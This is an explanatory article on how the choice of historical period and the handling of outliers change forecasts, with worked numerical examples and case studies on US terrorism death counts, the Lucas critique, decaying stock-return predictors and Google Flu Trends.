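# Forecasting from past data when conditions change quickly: how the choice of period and the treatment of outliers alter the answer

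## What does a forecast from past data assume?

Forecasting from past data, or extrapolation, means estimating a future value from a record of earlier ones. Insurers do this with claims, and hospitals do it with admissions. The record is usually a time series, which Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, define as any set of observations ordered by the passing of time. Anyone who extrapolates chooses, often without noticing, which stretch of the past to use and how to treat outliers, which are observations far from the rest. When conditions change quickly, these choices can change the forecast more than any refinement of the method.

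### The same process, past and future

Every extrapolation from past data assumes that the process that produced the data in the chosen period will also produce future data. Statisticians call this the data-generating process, and the term covers the average level of the observations, their spread and the relations between variables. For hospital admissions, it would include the age of the population, the illnesses in circulation, and the rules by which doctors admit people and clerks count them.

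*Underlying Assumptions*, from an engineering handbook by the US standards agency NIST, gives the simplest version of the assumption. It treats each measurement as a constant plus a random error, and requires the data to behave like random drawings from a fixed distribution, with a fixed location and a fixed variation. If these conditions hold, the forecaster only has to estimate the constant, usually by averaging past measurements, and use it as the forecast.

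A process whose statistical properties stay the same over time is stationary. In the usual technical definition, the expected value μ and the variance σ² are the same at every date, and the covariance between two observations depends only on how far apart they are in time. Castle and Hendry add that the dates do not matter in a stationary series, and one long stretch looks much like another. If it matters whether an observation comes from 1929 or 1945, the series is not stationary. They think almost all social, political, economic and environmental systems are non-stationary.

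Such systems can still be forecast. The textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* requires only that "something does not vary with time", and the something can be a rate of change instead of a level. For example, the yearly values 100, 103, 106 and 109 have an average of 104.5, which is a poor forecast of the next value. Robert Nau, in Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, warns that the average of a steadily rising series will always be too low. But the series rises by 3 each year, and a forecaster who adds the average change to the last value gets 112. This forecast still assumes that something stays constant, in this case the growth. The statistician Rob Hyndman writes in an R-bloggers post, *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, that forecasters rarely assume an unchanging environment, but they normally assume that it will keep changing in the way it has been.

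### Windows, bias and variance

The stretch of past data from which someone computes a forecast is the estimation window. An expanding window keeps everything from a fixed start, so it grows with each new observation. A rolling window keeps only the most recent stretch of fixed length and drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. The economists Anatolyev and Kitov treat both as ways of weighting the past. For a simple average, the forecast is

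forecast = Σ ωₜyₜ / Σ ωₜ

where yₜ is the observation at date t and ωₜ its weight. In an expanding window every weight is 1. In a rolling window the last w observations have weight 1 and all earlier ones have weight 0. A post-break window gives weight 1 only to observations after the last estimated change in the process, and a discounting scheme lets the weights shrink gradually with age.

A long window can introduce bias (systematic error) by including data that no longer apply, while a short window has more variance (random error from having few data). *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations, in which the mean changes once, from μ₁ to μ₂, after the 250th. The average of all 500 misses the new level by roughly (μ₁ − μ₂)/2, and more observations in the same proportions would not shrink that error. The average of the last 250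 avoids this bias because they all come from the new process, but it has more variance. If the observations are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has variance σ²/n, so halving the window doubles the variance.

Mean squared error combines bias and variance in one measure. For a forecast, it is the average of the squared errors. For an estimate, such as the estimate of the new level here, it equals squared bias plus variance. Suppose σ is 10 and the level moved by 2. The long window has a bias of 1 and a variance of 100/500 = 0.2, so its mean squared error is 1.2. The short window has no bias and a variance of 100/250 = 0.4, so its mean squared error is only 0.4. If the level moved by only 0.5, the long window's mean squared error falls to 0.0625 + 0.2, or about 0.26, while the short window's is still 0.4. Data known to be out of date can therefore improve an estimate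 if the change was small compared with the noise. Some formulas use this trade-off to calculate a window length.

### What can change

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. The easiest kind to see is a change in level, as in the series 10, 11, 9, 10, 20, 21, 19, 20. Castle and Hendry give the example of British birth rates, which dropped sharply after the introduction of oral contraception. An average that included years before the drop would have overstated later birth rates.

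A break in the growth rate is harder to spot at first. The series 10, 12, 14, 16, 21, 26, 31 rises by 2 a year and then by 5. Forecasts that extended the old trend would be too low by 3 in the first year of faster growth, 6 in the second and 9 in the third. The growth rate of longevity may also be changing. Castle and Hendry note that the average age of death in the western world has risen by about two days every week since around 1860, and that the improvement recently slowed in the United States.

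The spread of the data can change while the average stays the same. In the series 10, 11, 9, 10, 4, 17, 3, 16, both halves average 10, so a forecast of 10 remains right on average, but a margin of error computed from the first four values would be far too narrow for the last four. The spread can also shrink. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, cites the sharp fall in the volatility of several macroeconomic series around the mid-1980s, at the start of what economists call the Great Moderation. Relations between variables can also change abruptly, as in her example of the Great Recession two decades later, and a chart of any one variable may not reveal this.

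Drift is change that accumulates in small steps, so that no single year stands out, as in 10, 11, 10, 12, 11, 13, 12, 14. It can arise when each value equals the previous value plus a new shock, so that every shock has a permanent effect. Drift causes difficulty for methods that look for the date of a break. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) notes that when a change is gradual, or weak but persistent, the evidence for it may spread over several neighbouring dates.

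A series may also contain a single outlier, such as the 40 in 10, 11, 9, 10, 40, 10, 9, 11. The 40 might be a typing error, a one-off event, or something the process produces occasionally, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Castle and Hendry's chapter *Seeing into the Future* explains that failing to model a moderate outlier usually makes forecasts slightly worse for a short time, while overlooking a break in level can cause repeated errors in the same direction. In the chapter's artificial example, the model without the break produced a 95% range for the next value that was wider than the range of all previous observations.

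Which of these labels fits also depends on whether one looks at levels or changes. The yearly changes in the growth-rate series above are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, so the changes have a break in level. The differences between those changes are 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, which is a single spike. Likewise, a permanent jump in a level appears as one strange year in the growth figures. An analyst who deletes that year as a fluke and adds up the remaining growth will get every later level wrong.

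### The day the extreme value arrives

Suppose an agency records 10, 12, 9, 11 and 10 incidents in five successive years, then 90 in the sixth. The 90 could be a break or an outlier.

On the day of an unusual event, nobody can tell from the series whether its effect will last. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, describe such an event by its initial effect ω and a number δ between 0 and 1, the share of the effect that survives each period. After k periods, the remaining effect is ω × δᵏ. The event is a one-shot outlier if δ = 0, a permanent shift in level if δ = 1, and a temporary change if δ is in between, for which they suggest 0.7. On the day of the event k is 0, so the effect is ω in every case. At the last observation, the estimates for these three types, and for a fourth that works through the dynamics of the series itself,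 all equal the gap between that observation and the model's prediction, which makes the type of event, in their words, "impossible to empirically distinguish".

The forecasts still differ widely. If the ordinary level is about 10, the jump is about 80. For the seventh year, a one-shot outlier implies a count of 10, a temporary change with δ = 0.7 implies 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 66, and a permanent shift implies 90. Only later observations or information from outside the series, such as news that the agency had changed its definition of an incident, can distinguish between these cases.

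### One series, five forecasts

Four more years go by, and the full record reads:

10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 90, 14, 16, 15, 17

The later counts show that the level did not stay at 90. However, ordinary years averaged 10.4 before the extreme year and 15.5 after it, so the usual level may have risen. Here are five reasonable forecasts for the eleventh year.

| Method | Calculation | Forecast | Belief about the process |
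|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all years | 204 / 10 | 20.4 | Nothing has changed, and a year like the sixth comes about once in ten |
| Mean without the extreme year | 114 / 9 | 12.7 | Nothing has changed, and the sixth year will not recur |
| Median of all years | midpoint of 12 and 14 | 13 | Nothing has changed, and the aim is to predict a middling year |
| Mean of the years after the extreme one | 62 / 4 | 15.5 | The process changed, and the sixth year will not recur |
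| Mean of the last five years | 152 / 5 | 30.4 | Only recent years apply, and a year like the sixth comes about once in five |

All of these calculations are correct. The highest answer is nearly two and a half times the lowest only because the calculations start from different assumptions.

No year in the record came near the mean of all years (20.4) or the five-year mean (30.4), so neither describes a typical year, though either could be the right figure for a budget that has to cover many years, including bad ones. The median hardly responds to the size of the extreme event. If the sixth count had been 900 instead of 90, the median would still be 13, but the mean of all years would rise from 20.4 to 101.4. The five-year mean can change sharply when the extreme year drops out of the window. When the eleventh count replaces the sixth, a count of 16 would lower the next forecast from 30.4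 to 15.6, even though the process has not changed.

All five also assume the level is flat. Someone who saw growth in the last four counts could fit a straight line through them and forecast 17.5.

The forecast depends mostly on two judgments, whether the old period still applies and whether the extreme event can happen again. A forecaster who thinks both are true uses the long window and keeps the extreme year, which gives 20.4. Leaving that year out gives 12.7. A forecaster who thinks the old period no longer applies uses the short window, which gives 30.4 with the extreme year and 15.5 without it. In this series the second judgment matters more. Without the extreme year, the choice of period changes the forecast by less than 3, while including that year raises it by about 8 in the long window and about 15 in the short one. One extreme year has more weight in a shorter window, so a forecaster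 who uses only recent years because the older data seem outdated may end up with a forecast that depends mostly on a single observation.

The record gives some evidence on the first question. It has five ordinary years before the extreme one and four after it, and all the later counts are higher than all the earlier ones. A forecaster can at least run a backtest, forecasting each past year from only the data available before it and scoring the results. The record gives almost no evidence on the second question, because it holds only one extreme event. The blog Slate Star Codex shows the difficulty with the Haitian earthquake of 12 January 2010, which by its figures killed about 100,000 people. An average gives 20,000 earthquake deaths a year if it starts on 11 January and none if it starts on 13 January. According to the post, neither average is entirely fair, and no start date is obviously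 fair.

The invented series has the same problem. If an ordinary year brings 15.5 and any extreme year again brings 90, the expected count depends on the chance of an extreme year. At one in five, it is 0.8 × 15.5 + 0.2 × 90 = 30.4, the same as the five-year mean. At one in ten it is about 23, and at one in a hundred about 16.2. Ten years of data cannot show which chance is right, because even at one in a hundred, roughly one ten-year record in ten would contain an extreme year.

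## How much does the answer change if the data start after 9/11?

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, responded to a Washington Post article which argued that Americans were more likely to be killed by falling furniture than by terrorists. The article counted deaths since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and attributed the fear of terrorism to human psychology. Alexander objected to the start date. By his figures, counting from 12 September 2001 gives 5 to 10 terrorism deaths a year, while counting from 10 September gives 200.

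He meant his Haitian earthquake example as a parody of the same argument. Someone who started counting the day after the earthquake could show that furniture killed more Haitians than earthquakes did, and argue that Haiti need not prepare for earthquakes, even though the reason to prepare is the rare large ones.

No single furniture accident can kill thousands of people, so the average number of furniture deaths is roughly the same over any period of several years. The Post article therefore compared a figure that hardly depends on the start date with one that becomes at least 20 times larger if the count starts two days earlier.

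### Counts from 1975 to 2025

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a longer record in February 2026. Its analyst Alex Nowrasteh counted 3,577 people whom politically motivated terrorists murdered on US soil from 1975 through 2025. He left out attackers who died in their own attacks, hate crimes with no wider political goal, and killings by the state. The 9/11 attacks killed 2,979 of the 3,577, and the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168. More than half of the killers in the dataset murdered one person each.

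The full record has 3,577 deaths over 51 years, or about 70 a year. Excluding 9/11 leaves 598 deaths, or 11.7 a year, and also excluding Oklahoma City leaves 430, or 8.4 a year. The yearly risk to an American is about 1 in 4 million in the full record and 1 in 33 million without the two attacks.

Nowrasteh prefers to leave both out, because nobody can see how other attacks have varied on a chart that includes 9/11. To avoid choosing the exclusions by hand, he takes the logarithm of each attack's death toll, measures its distance from the median relative to the typical distance, and excludes any attack that scores above 3.5. Only these two attacks score that high. A high score means that an attack was far deadlier than the rest, but it isn't evidence about whether another one could happen.

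Starting the count after 9/11 drops the 26 years before the attacks as well as the attacks themselves. Nowrasteh's figures imply between 290 and 430 deaths after 9/11. The upper limit is all deaths in the data outside the two largest attacks. The lower limit adds about 188 right-wing and left-wing murders from 2008 or later to the roughly 100 people Islamist attackers killed in 2014–2019 and 2023–2025 alone. The table uses these limits wherever it gives a range.

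| Period and treatment | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1975–2025, all attacks | 70 |
| 1975–2025, without 9/11 | 11.7 |
| 1975–2025, without 9/11 and Oklahoma City | 8.4 |
| 1985–2025, all attacks | 84–87 |
| 11 September 2001 to 2025, all attacks | 135–140 |
| 12 September 2001 to 2025, all attacks | 12–18 |
| January 2020 to 10 September 2025, all attacks | 14 |

The 1985 row uses the start date Alexander said he would pick if he had to, because he thought jihadist terrorism began around then. The last row comes from an earlier version of the count, in the Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Violence Is Rare in the United States* (2025), which had 79 deaths in that period. Nowrasteh later revised the dataset after readers objected to some of his inclusions, so the new version may give a slightly different figure.

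Moving the start from 1975 to 1985 raises the average by about a fifth, but moving it from September 11 to September 12, 2001 divides the average by between 8 and 11. The start date matters this much only because it is close to the extreme event. The average that includes 9/11 also falls over time, because the same deaths are spread over more years. The 9/11 deaths alone came to about 200 a year when Alexander wrote and about 123 a year by the end of 2025.

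Starting the data on 12 September 2001 gives a higher figure (12–18) than using the full record without the two largest attacks (8.4), because the three deadliest three-year periods without those attacks are all recent. Terrorists killed 110 people in 2014–2016, 71 in 2017–2019 and 53 in 2023–2025. That is an average of 26 a year over those nine years, compared with fewer than 5 a year over the other 42, excluding the two largest attacks.

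Nowrasteh nevertheless concludes that the killings are not increasing. His statistical test covers the number of attacks, not deaths. His best estimate is a rise of 7 percent every three years, which he could not distinguish from zero. That rate would nearly triple the number of attacks over the whole record, so the test is compatible with both no increase and a large one.

### Did 9/11 change the process?

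The best case for starting after 9/11 is that the attacks changed the data-generating process, so earlier years no longer apply. Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe describe several such changes in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). American police and intelligence agencies built up counterterrorism after 9/11, and Byman and McCabe think this largely deters the planning of large attacks. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have both lost many leaders, and the Islamic State no longer holds territory where it can train people. In the CSIS data, the authorities have foiled far more jihadist plots than jihadists have carried out, while for left-wing and right-wing terrorists completed attacks outnumber foiled plots. If these changes last, a forecast based on data that include 9/11 is biased upwards.

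But these changes don't justify starting the data on 12 September 2001, because new security measures took time to work and the jihadist groups weakened over two decades. An analyst who cared only about security would start the data when the main measures took effect, and would choose the same date if the 9/11 plot had failed. The risk could also have risen after 9/11. Alexander thought that the attacks might have made terrorists more ambitious, security forces more watchful, or both.

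The best case against starting after 9/11 is that the excluded event determines the start date. Suppose attacks on that scale happen at random, with the same small chance every year. Whatever that chance is, a count that starts the day after the latest attack will contain none, and a count that starts on the day itself will contain exactly one. The length of the quiet period gives some information about the chance, since a long gap is more likely when such attacks are rare, but an average of deaths over the gap does not use that information.

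The period since 9/11 is too short to show much about the chance of another attack on that scale. If that chance were 3 percent a year, about half of all 24-year periods would contain no such attack. Yet a 3 percent chance of 2,979 deaths adds 89 expected deaths a year, several times the number from all other attacks.

A count of deaths also leaves out near misses. In *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, Byman and McCabe (2025) recall the 2006 plot to bomb nine transatlantic flights at once and the 2009 attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit. Both came after 9/11 and show that some attackers still wanted to kill hundreds of people or more, but neither adds to the averages above. The 2006 plot is also evidence against a higher estimate, because the plotters failed.

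I find it plausible that the process changed, and that is a reason to think another 9/11 has become less likely. But it doesn't justify setting the chance at zero, as people do when they use an average that starts on 12 September 2001 to forecast all terrorism deaths.

### A typical year or expected deaths

Part of the disagreement is about what the forecast is for. A forecast of what next year will probably look like can leave out 9/11, since 50 of the 51 years in the record had nothing like it. That leaves 8.4 a year from the long record or 12–18 a year from the years since 9/11. The recent figure seems better to me because the later years have been deadlier.

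Expected deaths are the average over many possible futures, so an estimate of them has to include the rare large attack, weighted by its chance. Suppose other attacks kill 15 people a year and an extreme one kills 2,979. If the yearly chance of an extreme attack is 1 in 51, as in Cato's record, expected deaths are 15 + 2,979/51, or about 73 a year. At 1 in 500 they are about 21, and at zero they are 15. Researchers have tried to estimate the chance of an extreme attack from the sizes of smaller ones.

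A government deciding how much to spend on preventing terrorism needs to know the expected number of deaths, because much of the reason for spending the money is to prevent another 9/11. The furniture comparison also needed expected deaths, because it was about how much people should worry, but it used a figure for ordinary years instead. Even the right average wouldn't show how many people would have died without the extra security, because the 12–18 deaths a year occurred while it was in place.

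A future attack could also kill far more people than the worst one so far. Alexander had a friend who worried about terrorists stealing a nuclear weapon and killing 3 million people. One such attack in a century would average 30,000 deaths a year. The data can't capture this risk, whichever start date is chosen, because such an attack has never happened.

### Who the deadliest attackers are

The same exclusions change which ideology appears most dangerous. These are the shares of murder victims in Cato's 2026 data, with small categories left out:

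| Attacks included | Deaths | Islamist | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,577 | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| Without 9/11 | 598 | 23% | 61% | 11% |
| Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City | 430 | 32% | 45% | 16% |

Left-wing attackers killed 68 people in every row, so their share rises from 2 to 16 percent only because the total falls. Islamists are by far the deadliest group when all attacks are included, and right-wing attackers are the deadliest once 9/11 is excluded. Right-wing attackers killed 5.3 people for every one whom left-wing attackers killed if the data include Oklahoma City, and 2.9 if they don't. Nowrasteh wrote on the Cato Institute blog that some critics strongly objected to removing outliers.

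In shorter periods, a single attack can decide the ranking. In the earlier Cato count for the years since 2020, right-wing attackers were responsible for over half of the 79 deaths, left-wing attackers for 22 percent and Islamists for 21 percent, or about 17 deaths. One man caused 14 of those deaths when he drove into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Without that attack, the Islamist share would be about 5 percent.

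The 1975 start date is open to a similar complaint, since it falls partway through a wave of left-wing terrorism that began in the 1960s. Nowrasteh replies that those groups set off many bombs but killed few people. The Weathermen's bombings killed nobody, and the Black Liberation Army killed at most 16 people. So an earlier start would change a count of attacks much more than a count of deaths.

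### Five incidents in half a year

A dispute in 2025 depended on data from a much shorter period, the first half of that year. Byman and McCabe's CSIS report used 750 terrorist attacks and foiled plots in the United States between 1 January 1994 and 4 July 2025, including those that killed nobody. They counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident in the first half of 2025. They wrote that left-wing attacks had outnumbered far-right ones for the first time in more than 30 years, and that the left was on pace for its most violent year in that period.

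According to their report, left-wing incidents averaged 0.6 a year in 1994–2000 and 4.0 a year in 2016–2024. Right-wing incidents averaged 21 a year in 1994–2000, 7 a year in the following decade, and 20 a year in 2011–2024. In the decade before the report, left-wing attackers killed 13 people, jihadists 82 and right-wing attackers 112. Byman and McCabe thought the fall in right-wing attacks was probably temporary.

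Michael Jensen and Amy Cooter replied in *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (Just Security, 2025) that five incidents are too few to support a claim about a trend, and that a few more right-wing cases would erase the gap. They also objected to the comparison with the recent past, noting that there were eight left-wing incidents in each of 2020 and 2022, and that far-right incidents greatly outnumbered them even then.

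The choice of baseline makes a large difference. If left-wing incidents had continued at the same pace, 2025 would have ended with ten. That is about 17 times the average for 1994–2000, two and a half times the average for 2016–2024, and only a quarter more than in 2020 or 2022. It is also half the usual number of right-wing incidents. The 30-year record is a record only since 1994, when the data begin. According to the CSIS report, the left has not returned to its violence of the 1960s and 1970s.

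A rough calculation suggests that the fall in right-wing incidents is the stronger half of the finding. If left-wing incidents came independently at 4 a year, about 5 percent of half-years would have five or more. That is only somewhat unusual, and incidents like these tend to cluster. In the summer of 2022, for example, left-wing attackers carried out six firebombings against anti-abortion targets around the time the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. If right-wing incidents came independently at 20 a year, only about one half-year in 2,000 would have one or none. Byman also called the right-wing decline "much more striking" and said that even ten left-wing incidents would be few compared with the right-wing peak, as Yousef (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising*.

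Besides chance, the count of one could reflect cases that CSIS apparently left out, which Jensen and Cooter listed. In one, a neo-Nazi teenager was accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate President Trump. Others were plots against an Islamic center, a shopping mall and synagogues, and half a dozen attacks or plots at schools. Counting all of them would bring the right-wing total to about a dozen, close to the usual rate. But applying the same broader rules to earlier years would probably add cases there too, so a consistent recount might still show a fall.

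Broader rules could also add to the left-wing total. CSIS excluded more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and facilities, which it classed as vandalism, and put three attacks connected with Israel and Gaza in a separate category. Another dataset, which Jensen helped produce, included 154 terrorist plots and attacks of all kinds in the same six months, 85 percent more than a year earlier. Because the definitions differ so much, a difference of four incidents is weak evidence of which side is more violent.

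Insight Threat Intelligence's *Is left-wing terrorism on the rise in the US?* (2025) rebuilt the CSIS data, compared left-wing incidents across 5-year and 10-year intervals, and found no statistically significant increase. It concluded that left-wing terrorism was stable and that the CSIS finding was premature, though not necessarily wrong.

These tests are weak because a record of 31 full years yields only about six 5-year intervals or three 10-year ones. The analyst also left out the half-year that started the argument. The CSIS averages imply about 4 left-wing incidents in the seven years to 2000 and 36 in the nine years to 2024. A constant rate would very rarely produce such an uneven split. The longer rise therefore looks real in the CSIS data, even if some of it comes from better reporting, but the jump in 2025 could easily be chance.

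Byman and McCabe conceded much of the criticism in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*. They wrote that critics who had raised the problems of small numbers and coding rules "are not wrong", and agreed that a few borderline cases can change an apparent trend. They still held that policymakers need such data to decide where to put resources. Byman told NPR that more or less inclusive rules would change the numbers but not the general trends. He may be right, but confirming it would require recounting the cases under other rules.

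The end of a period can matter as much as its start. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* examines a dataset of radicalized individuals in which 100 of the 234 far-left cases from 2015 to 2022 are from 2020. The trend looks alarming if it ends in 2020, but the problem looks small if analysts treat that year as an outlier.

The CSIS figures may be hard to reproduce. CSIS warns users of its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that it has refined its definitions and coding rules, and that the current data may not match the numbers in its earlier reports.

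## Why do patterns in past data stop holding?

Terrorism forecasts can go wrong because police get better at stopping plots, attackers adapt, or researchers change what they count. Forecasts in economics, finance and public health fail for similar reasons. The average level of a series may shift, people may respond to a new policy or to the pattern itself, or the way the data are measured may change. These causes overlap, since a new policy often shows up in the data as a shift in the average.

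### The level shifts

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that most large forecast failures come from shifts in level that the forecasting model does not include. Other faults usually do less harm. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales as a long-run average plus an effect for how far the weather differs from normal. If the weather's effect doubles and nobody notices, or if the model leaves out the weather altogether, the forecasts will be too low on some days and too high on others, but the errors will roughly cancel out. But if average sales rise from 10 to 20, the forecasts will be too low by about 10 until someone changes the model.

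Many economic models assume that a series returns to its old average. A simple one is

forecast = μ + ρ(y − μ)

where μ is the long-run average, y is the latest value and ρ is the share of the gap between them that lasts into the next period. Suppose μ is 10, ρ is 0.5, and the true average moves to 20. Apart from random noise, the series then rises from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The model forecasts 10, 12.5 and 13.75, so it is too low by 5 each time. The error is (1 − ρ) times the size of the shift, and it does not shrink. The model also gets the direction wrong. When the series is at 15, the model predicts a fall to 12.5, and the series rises to 17.5. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), models that return to an average are very common in forecasting and often make large, systematic errors for this reason.

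American inflation forecasts have erred in the same direction for years at a time. Rossi compared forecasts from the Federal Reserve and a survey of professional forecasters with actual inflation. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980, when oil prices repeatedly pushed inflation up, and then too high for two decades.

One protection is to forecast that the next value will equal the latest one. In the table below, a series stays at 10 for 20 years, then moves to 20 and stays there.

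| Year after the shift | Actual value | Forecast from the old average | Forecast from the average of all years so far | Forecast from the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10.9 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

The latest value is wrong once and then right. The average of all years is still 8 too low in the sixth year.

In calm times the latest value is a worse forecast than the known average, because it includes last period's noise. If a series varies independently around a constant level with standard deviation σ, forecasting from the average gives a mean squared error of σ². Forecasting from the latest value gives 2σ², since both the old value and the new one contain noise. With σ = 2, these errors are 4 and 8. If the level then moves by 10, the error from using the old average rises to 104, while the error from using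 the latest value returns to 8 after the first miss. The difference of 96 in one such period offsets the extra error of 4 in each of 24 calm periods. After a shift, the latest value is the better forecast if the shift was larger than σ.

When conditions are stable, using the latest value as the forecast loses less accuracy if the series moves slowly. In the model above, its mean squared error is 2/(1 + ρ) times that of the best forecast, or 1.33 times when ρ is 0.5 and 1.05 times when ρ is 0.9.

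A forecaster can also keep the model and add its latest error to the next forecast. In the earlier example, the model was 5 too low in the first period, so the second forecast becomes 12.5 + 5 = 17.5, which is exactly right. Using the latest value as the forecast would have given 15.

During the Great Recession, a model that predicted Britain's yearly economic growth from past growth, fitted to data up to 2007, made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2008 to mid-2011 that were too high by 1.1 percentage points on average. Forecasting from the latest value instead cut this bias to 0.1 points, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) barely fell, from 1.65 points to 1.61. Adding the model's latest error to each new forecast cut the bias just as much and reduced the typical error to 0.98 points. For British unemployment in 2009–2014, when the level did not shift, the same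 correction raised one model's typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10.

How long a shift affects forecasts depends on how much history the method uses. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated artificial monthly series with and without a shift of three standard deviations, keeping everything else the same. A method that repeated the value from the same month a year earlier became less accurate only if the shift fell within the last year. A neural network that used the last 18 months did badly after shifts within those months and was almost unaffected by earlier ones. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history was slightly less accurate even after old shifts, but a shift six months back affected it far less than the other two.

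### People respond to new rules

Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation estimated under one economic policy cannot show what would happen under another. Households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect. When a new policy changes their expectations, they behave differently, and the relation in the data changes too. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

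His leading example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models of the time treated it as a permanent trade-off, which implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting more inflation. A simple example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose only unexpected inflation affects hiring, so that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

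While people expect inflation of 2 percent, the data follow the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that treats this line as fixed will think that raising inflation to 4 percent can reduce unemployment from 5 percent to 4. This works in the first year, but once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent and the line becomes unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. Because only the level of the line has shifted, forecasts from the old line are now too low by 1 point every year.

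The slope of a relationship can also change. In the model of consumption that Lucas used, households spend more of an increase in income if they expect it to last. His equation implies that they immediately spend k(1 − βλ) of each extra dollar, where k is the share of long-run income they consume, β measures how much they value future income, and λ is high when most changes in income are temporary. With k = 0.9 and β = 0.95, they spend 30 cents if λ is 0.7 and 73 cents if λ is 0.2. If a government switches from one-off rebates to a permanent tax cut, spending could rise more than twice as much as you would predict from past data.

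Lucas accepted that the models could make short-term forecasts reasonably well. He noted that forecasters ignored data from before 1947, although in theory more data should have helped, and that they adjusted their models to correct for recent errors. He thought these practices worked because the relationships in the models were drifting, partly as people adapted. Forecasters can follow slow drift by repeatedly correcting a model, but these corrections can't show how people will respond to a policy they have not yet experienced.

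Forecasters also cannot tell from the critique how quickly a relation will change. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve changed its policy to fight inflation much harder. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders may have adjusted faster than the people who set wages and prices. An old relation can therefore remain useful for forecasts a year or two ahead, even after a major change of policy.

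Successful policy can also hide a relation that still exists. Rossi points out that if policymakers try to remove all predictable changes in a variable, their policy may be the reason models fail to predict it. Suppose low unemployment pushes inflation up, but the central bank always raises interest rates just enough to prevent this. The data will then show no link between unemployment and inflation, and a forecaster who concludes that low unemployment is harmless will be wrong if the central bank stops acting.

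### People respond to the pattern itself

A pattern can also weaken because people learn about it. If investors discover that a certain kind of share tends to do well, they can buy it earlier, which raises its price and leaves less profit for later buyers. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 company characteristics that 80 published studies had used to predict share returns. For most of these characteristics, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

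| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

These averages imply that returns fell by 31 percent after the original data ended and by 55 percent after publication. The main estimates are slightly different, 26 and 58 percent, because McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor with its own earlier returns. Their estimated falls in the monthly return are 0.150 and 0.337 percentage points.

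The timing of the fall helps to distinguish three explanations. Researchers who try many predictors will find some that worked only by chance, and the returns from these should disappear as soon as the original data end. If the returns are a reward for taking risk, publication should make no difference, because investors will still want to be paid for the risk. If the returns come from mistakes in share prices, they should fall after publication, as investors who read the study trade on the mistakes and so correct the prices.

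The results are consistent with both chance and investors' use of the research. Chance can explain at most the 26 percent fall before publication, since some investors had probably seen early drafts by then. Publication therefore accounts for at least the other 32 percentage points. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, and returns fell more for shares that were cheaper to trade, as one would expect if investors were using the research. But the returns did not disappear, possibly because of trading costs and risk.

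If chance explains part of the fall, then part of the original pattern never existed. Such a pattern can fail even if the process that generates the data stays the same, and using more recent data would not have kept the forecaster from choosing it.

A long record can mislead here, even though more data usually reduce random error. On average, the original data covered 323 months, the gap between the end of those data and publication lasted 56 months, and the period after publication covered 156 months. If we treat the average predictor as a single series, its mean return over all 535 months is about 0.47 percent a month, almost 80 percent above its return after publication.

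### The measurement changes

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With so many terms and so few data points, some were bound to match by chance. They removed terms that followed the seasons, such as searches about high school basketball, but the first version's estimates still partly reflected winter rather than flu. The system completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season.

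Google's engineers updated the system that year, but it later failed in a different way. Its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. They exceeded the actual level by more than 50 percent in the 2011–2012 season and at one point in the following season were more than double the CDC's figure.

Changes to Google's search engine probably contributed to the later errors. In June 2011 the company said it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 it said that people who searched for symptoms such as a cough would now see possible diagnoses. Both changes could increase searches about flu without an increase in illness. News coverage of a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search, but this is unlikely to have raised the estimates for two years, and the updated system had handled an earlier flu scare. Google never published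 the 45 search terms it used, so the evidence is indirect, but searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold did follow the errors closely.

Official figures usually arrived two weeks late, but a simple model that used them together with the time of year would have had an average error 36 percent smaller than Google's. A model that combined the official figures with Google's estimates and recent errors would have had less than half Google's error. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but someone needed to keep checking them against doctors' reports.

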